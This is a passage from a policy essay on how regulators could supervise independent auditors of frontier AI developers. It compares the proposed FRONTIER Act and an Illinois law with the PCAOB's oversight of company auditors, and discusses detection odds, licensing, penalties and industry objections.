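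### How a supervisor could detect a lenient auditor

A licensing body needs a way to tell which auditors have lost their independence. Suppose an auditor's notes for one audit contain 300 entries, five of which record worrying test results that the auditor left out of the report without explanation.

A supervisor who reads 30 of the entries in the auditor's working papers at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the auditor does the same thing every year and the supervisor inspects every year, the chance of catching it within three years is 80%. Comparing the notes with each draft of the report would work better, because it shows which findings disappeared and when. But a supervisor can't inspect notes that the auditor never made or that the developer didn't let it make.

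*Repeat tests.* The supervisor could have someone else repeat some of the auditor's measurements, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order fresh assessments for this purpose. Suppose the auditor measured how often a filter blocks dangerous requests in 40 different situations, and a second team gets clearly different results in 12 of them. A careless auditor should err in both directions equally often, so carelessness alone would make at least 11 of the 12 errors favour the developer only about 1 time in 300. If that happens, the auditor might be biased or might have used a faulty tool. This check can't distinguish a lenient auditor from an unskilled one when the errors are missed problems, because missing a problem always favours the developer.

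Auditors can list their shares, other income, former employers and any talks about future jobs in a conflict register. Relying on auditors to fill in the register themselves is a weakness, so a supervisor should ask developers for the same information and compare the two. If an auditor lists no job talks but the developer's records show that it offered her a post in May, the supervisor can ask about that offer.

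If one auditor reports far fewer serious problems than the others, it might be lenient or it might have safer clients. When developers choose their own auditors, it is hard to tell which. Random assignment by the state would make the comparison fairer, but with only a few developers, a supervisor would still need several years of reports to draw much of a conclusion.

An auditor that lost its licence would lose all its clients at once. In the earlier model, where the auditor cares only about money, one with three equal clients and a 50% chance of dismissal for reporting a problem would report it only if the chance of exposure were above 17%. A single inspection like the one above would be enough to make it report, provided that the supervisor actually revoked the licence.

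The FRONTIER Act would make revocation of an IVO's licence compulsory in some cases, including when a developer's safeguards prove inadequate after the IVO has verified its models. The IVO could keep its licence only if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had failed to carry it out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. Developers might then overlook the few serious warnings in a long list.

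The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few small organisations would take the work without such protection, since none of them could pay the damages. But an auditor that concealed a problem would have little to fear from the courts, so the main deterrent would have to be the threat of losing its licence.

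### The American audit regulator as a model

The PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002, already does much of this for the auditors of American listed companies. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, then read the working papers and question the auditors. It can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration. Most of its budget comes from compulsory fees on listed companies, so no company can cut off its funding after a harsh inspection.

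An AI regulator should base its inspection schedule on how dangerous the auditee's models are, rather than copy the existing schedule. Under the existing schedule, every AI evaluator would count as small, and at recent rates a developer could release about ten major models between inspections.

Inspection hasn't made company audits reliably good. In 2023, the PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, though that figure overstates the problem because the inspectors chose many of those audits for their risk. Much of what inspectors learn also stays private, including criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

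Auditors have also undermined the PCAOB's inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB, learned from leaked information which of its audits inspectors would examine, and improved those files beforehand. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. An AI regulator would recruit from an even smaller group of people, so it should expect similar leaks and choose some of its inspections at the last minute.

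Severe penalties are hard to use when there are few auditors. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. Its collapse left four very large audit firms. If frontier AI had three licensed auditors, revoking one licence would remove a third of them, and officials might look for reasons not to do it. Officials would need smaller penalties that they were willing to use, such as suspending a lead auditor or stopping a firm from taking new clients.

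Politicians can threaten a regulator too. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision.

### Objections to compulsory audits and licensing

Critics of compulsory audits worry that developers will do only what the law demands. This is a serious problem for the Illinois law, because the developer writes the framework it is audited against. A developer that promises to test every model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks could fail its audit by skipping one test, while a developer that promises to test "where appropriate" could skip many and pass. Developers that now give evaluators generous access might also cut it back to the legal minimum.

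The state can set the minimum itself, as California's November report recommends. The IVO assessments in the FRONTIER Act would also help, because an IVO could find a vague framework inadequate. Neither measure helps in Illinois, where the audit would mostly show whether developers keep their promises. That is still worth knowing, since customers currently can't find out.

TechNet, a technology industry group, raised a different objection. It complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Senator John Curran had earlier said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added rules on who qualifies and what the audit must cover, which largely answers Curran's objection. TechNet's complaint has less force against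 the Illinois bill than it would against the federal one, because checking whether a company ran a test it promised takes little subjective judgement.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and it could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish those two risks, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree, and a lenient one could defend almost any answer. IVOs would be easier to supervise if regulations specified which safeguards to require for each dangerous ability.

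Licensing could also keep out new auditors. An applicant under the FRONTIER Act would have to describe its methods, its staff's qualifications and its subcontractors, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A large consulting firm could write such an application much more easily than six researchers could. Depending on how strictly officials applied the independence test, they might reject METR for using free computing credit from developers, or accept a firm that sells developers' products. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on barriers to entry and on how independent the IVOs are, which should at least make these problems visible. Provisional licences for narrow work, such as biosecurity tests, would give small organisations a way to enter the field.

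Established auditors may try to influence the licensing body, for example by asking for expensive requirements that newcomers can't meet. The Commerce Department also has a mission to promote American business, so its officials may not want to license the toughest auditors. This is a stronger reason to put the licensing body elsewhere than to give up licensing, because without licences the developer alone would decide who is fit to audit it.

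Assigning auditors takes expertise that the state may lack. Officials who don't know the field could send an auditor with no biologists to a developer whose main danger is biological weapons. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. That system may be hard to staff. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined California's emergency services office, but another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

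Assigning auditors takes much less expertise than auditing. Officials would need a list of licensed auditors, their specialities and their conflicts of interest, and could then draw at random from those qualified for each developer. A handful of people could run this process, with a panel of outside scientists deciding which specialities each developer requires. The draw would have little effect if only one auditor qualified, so the state would also need to help train more.
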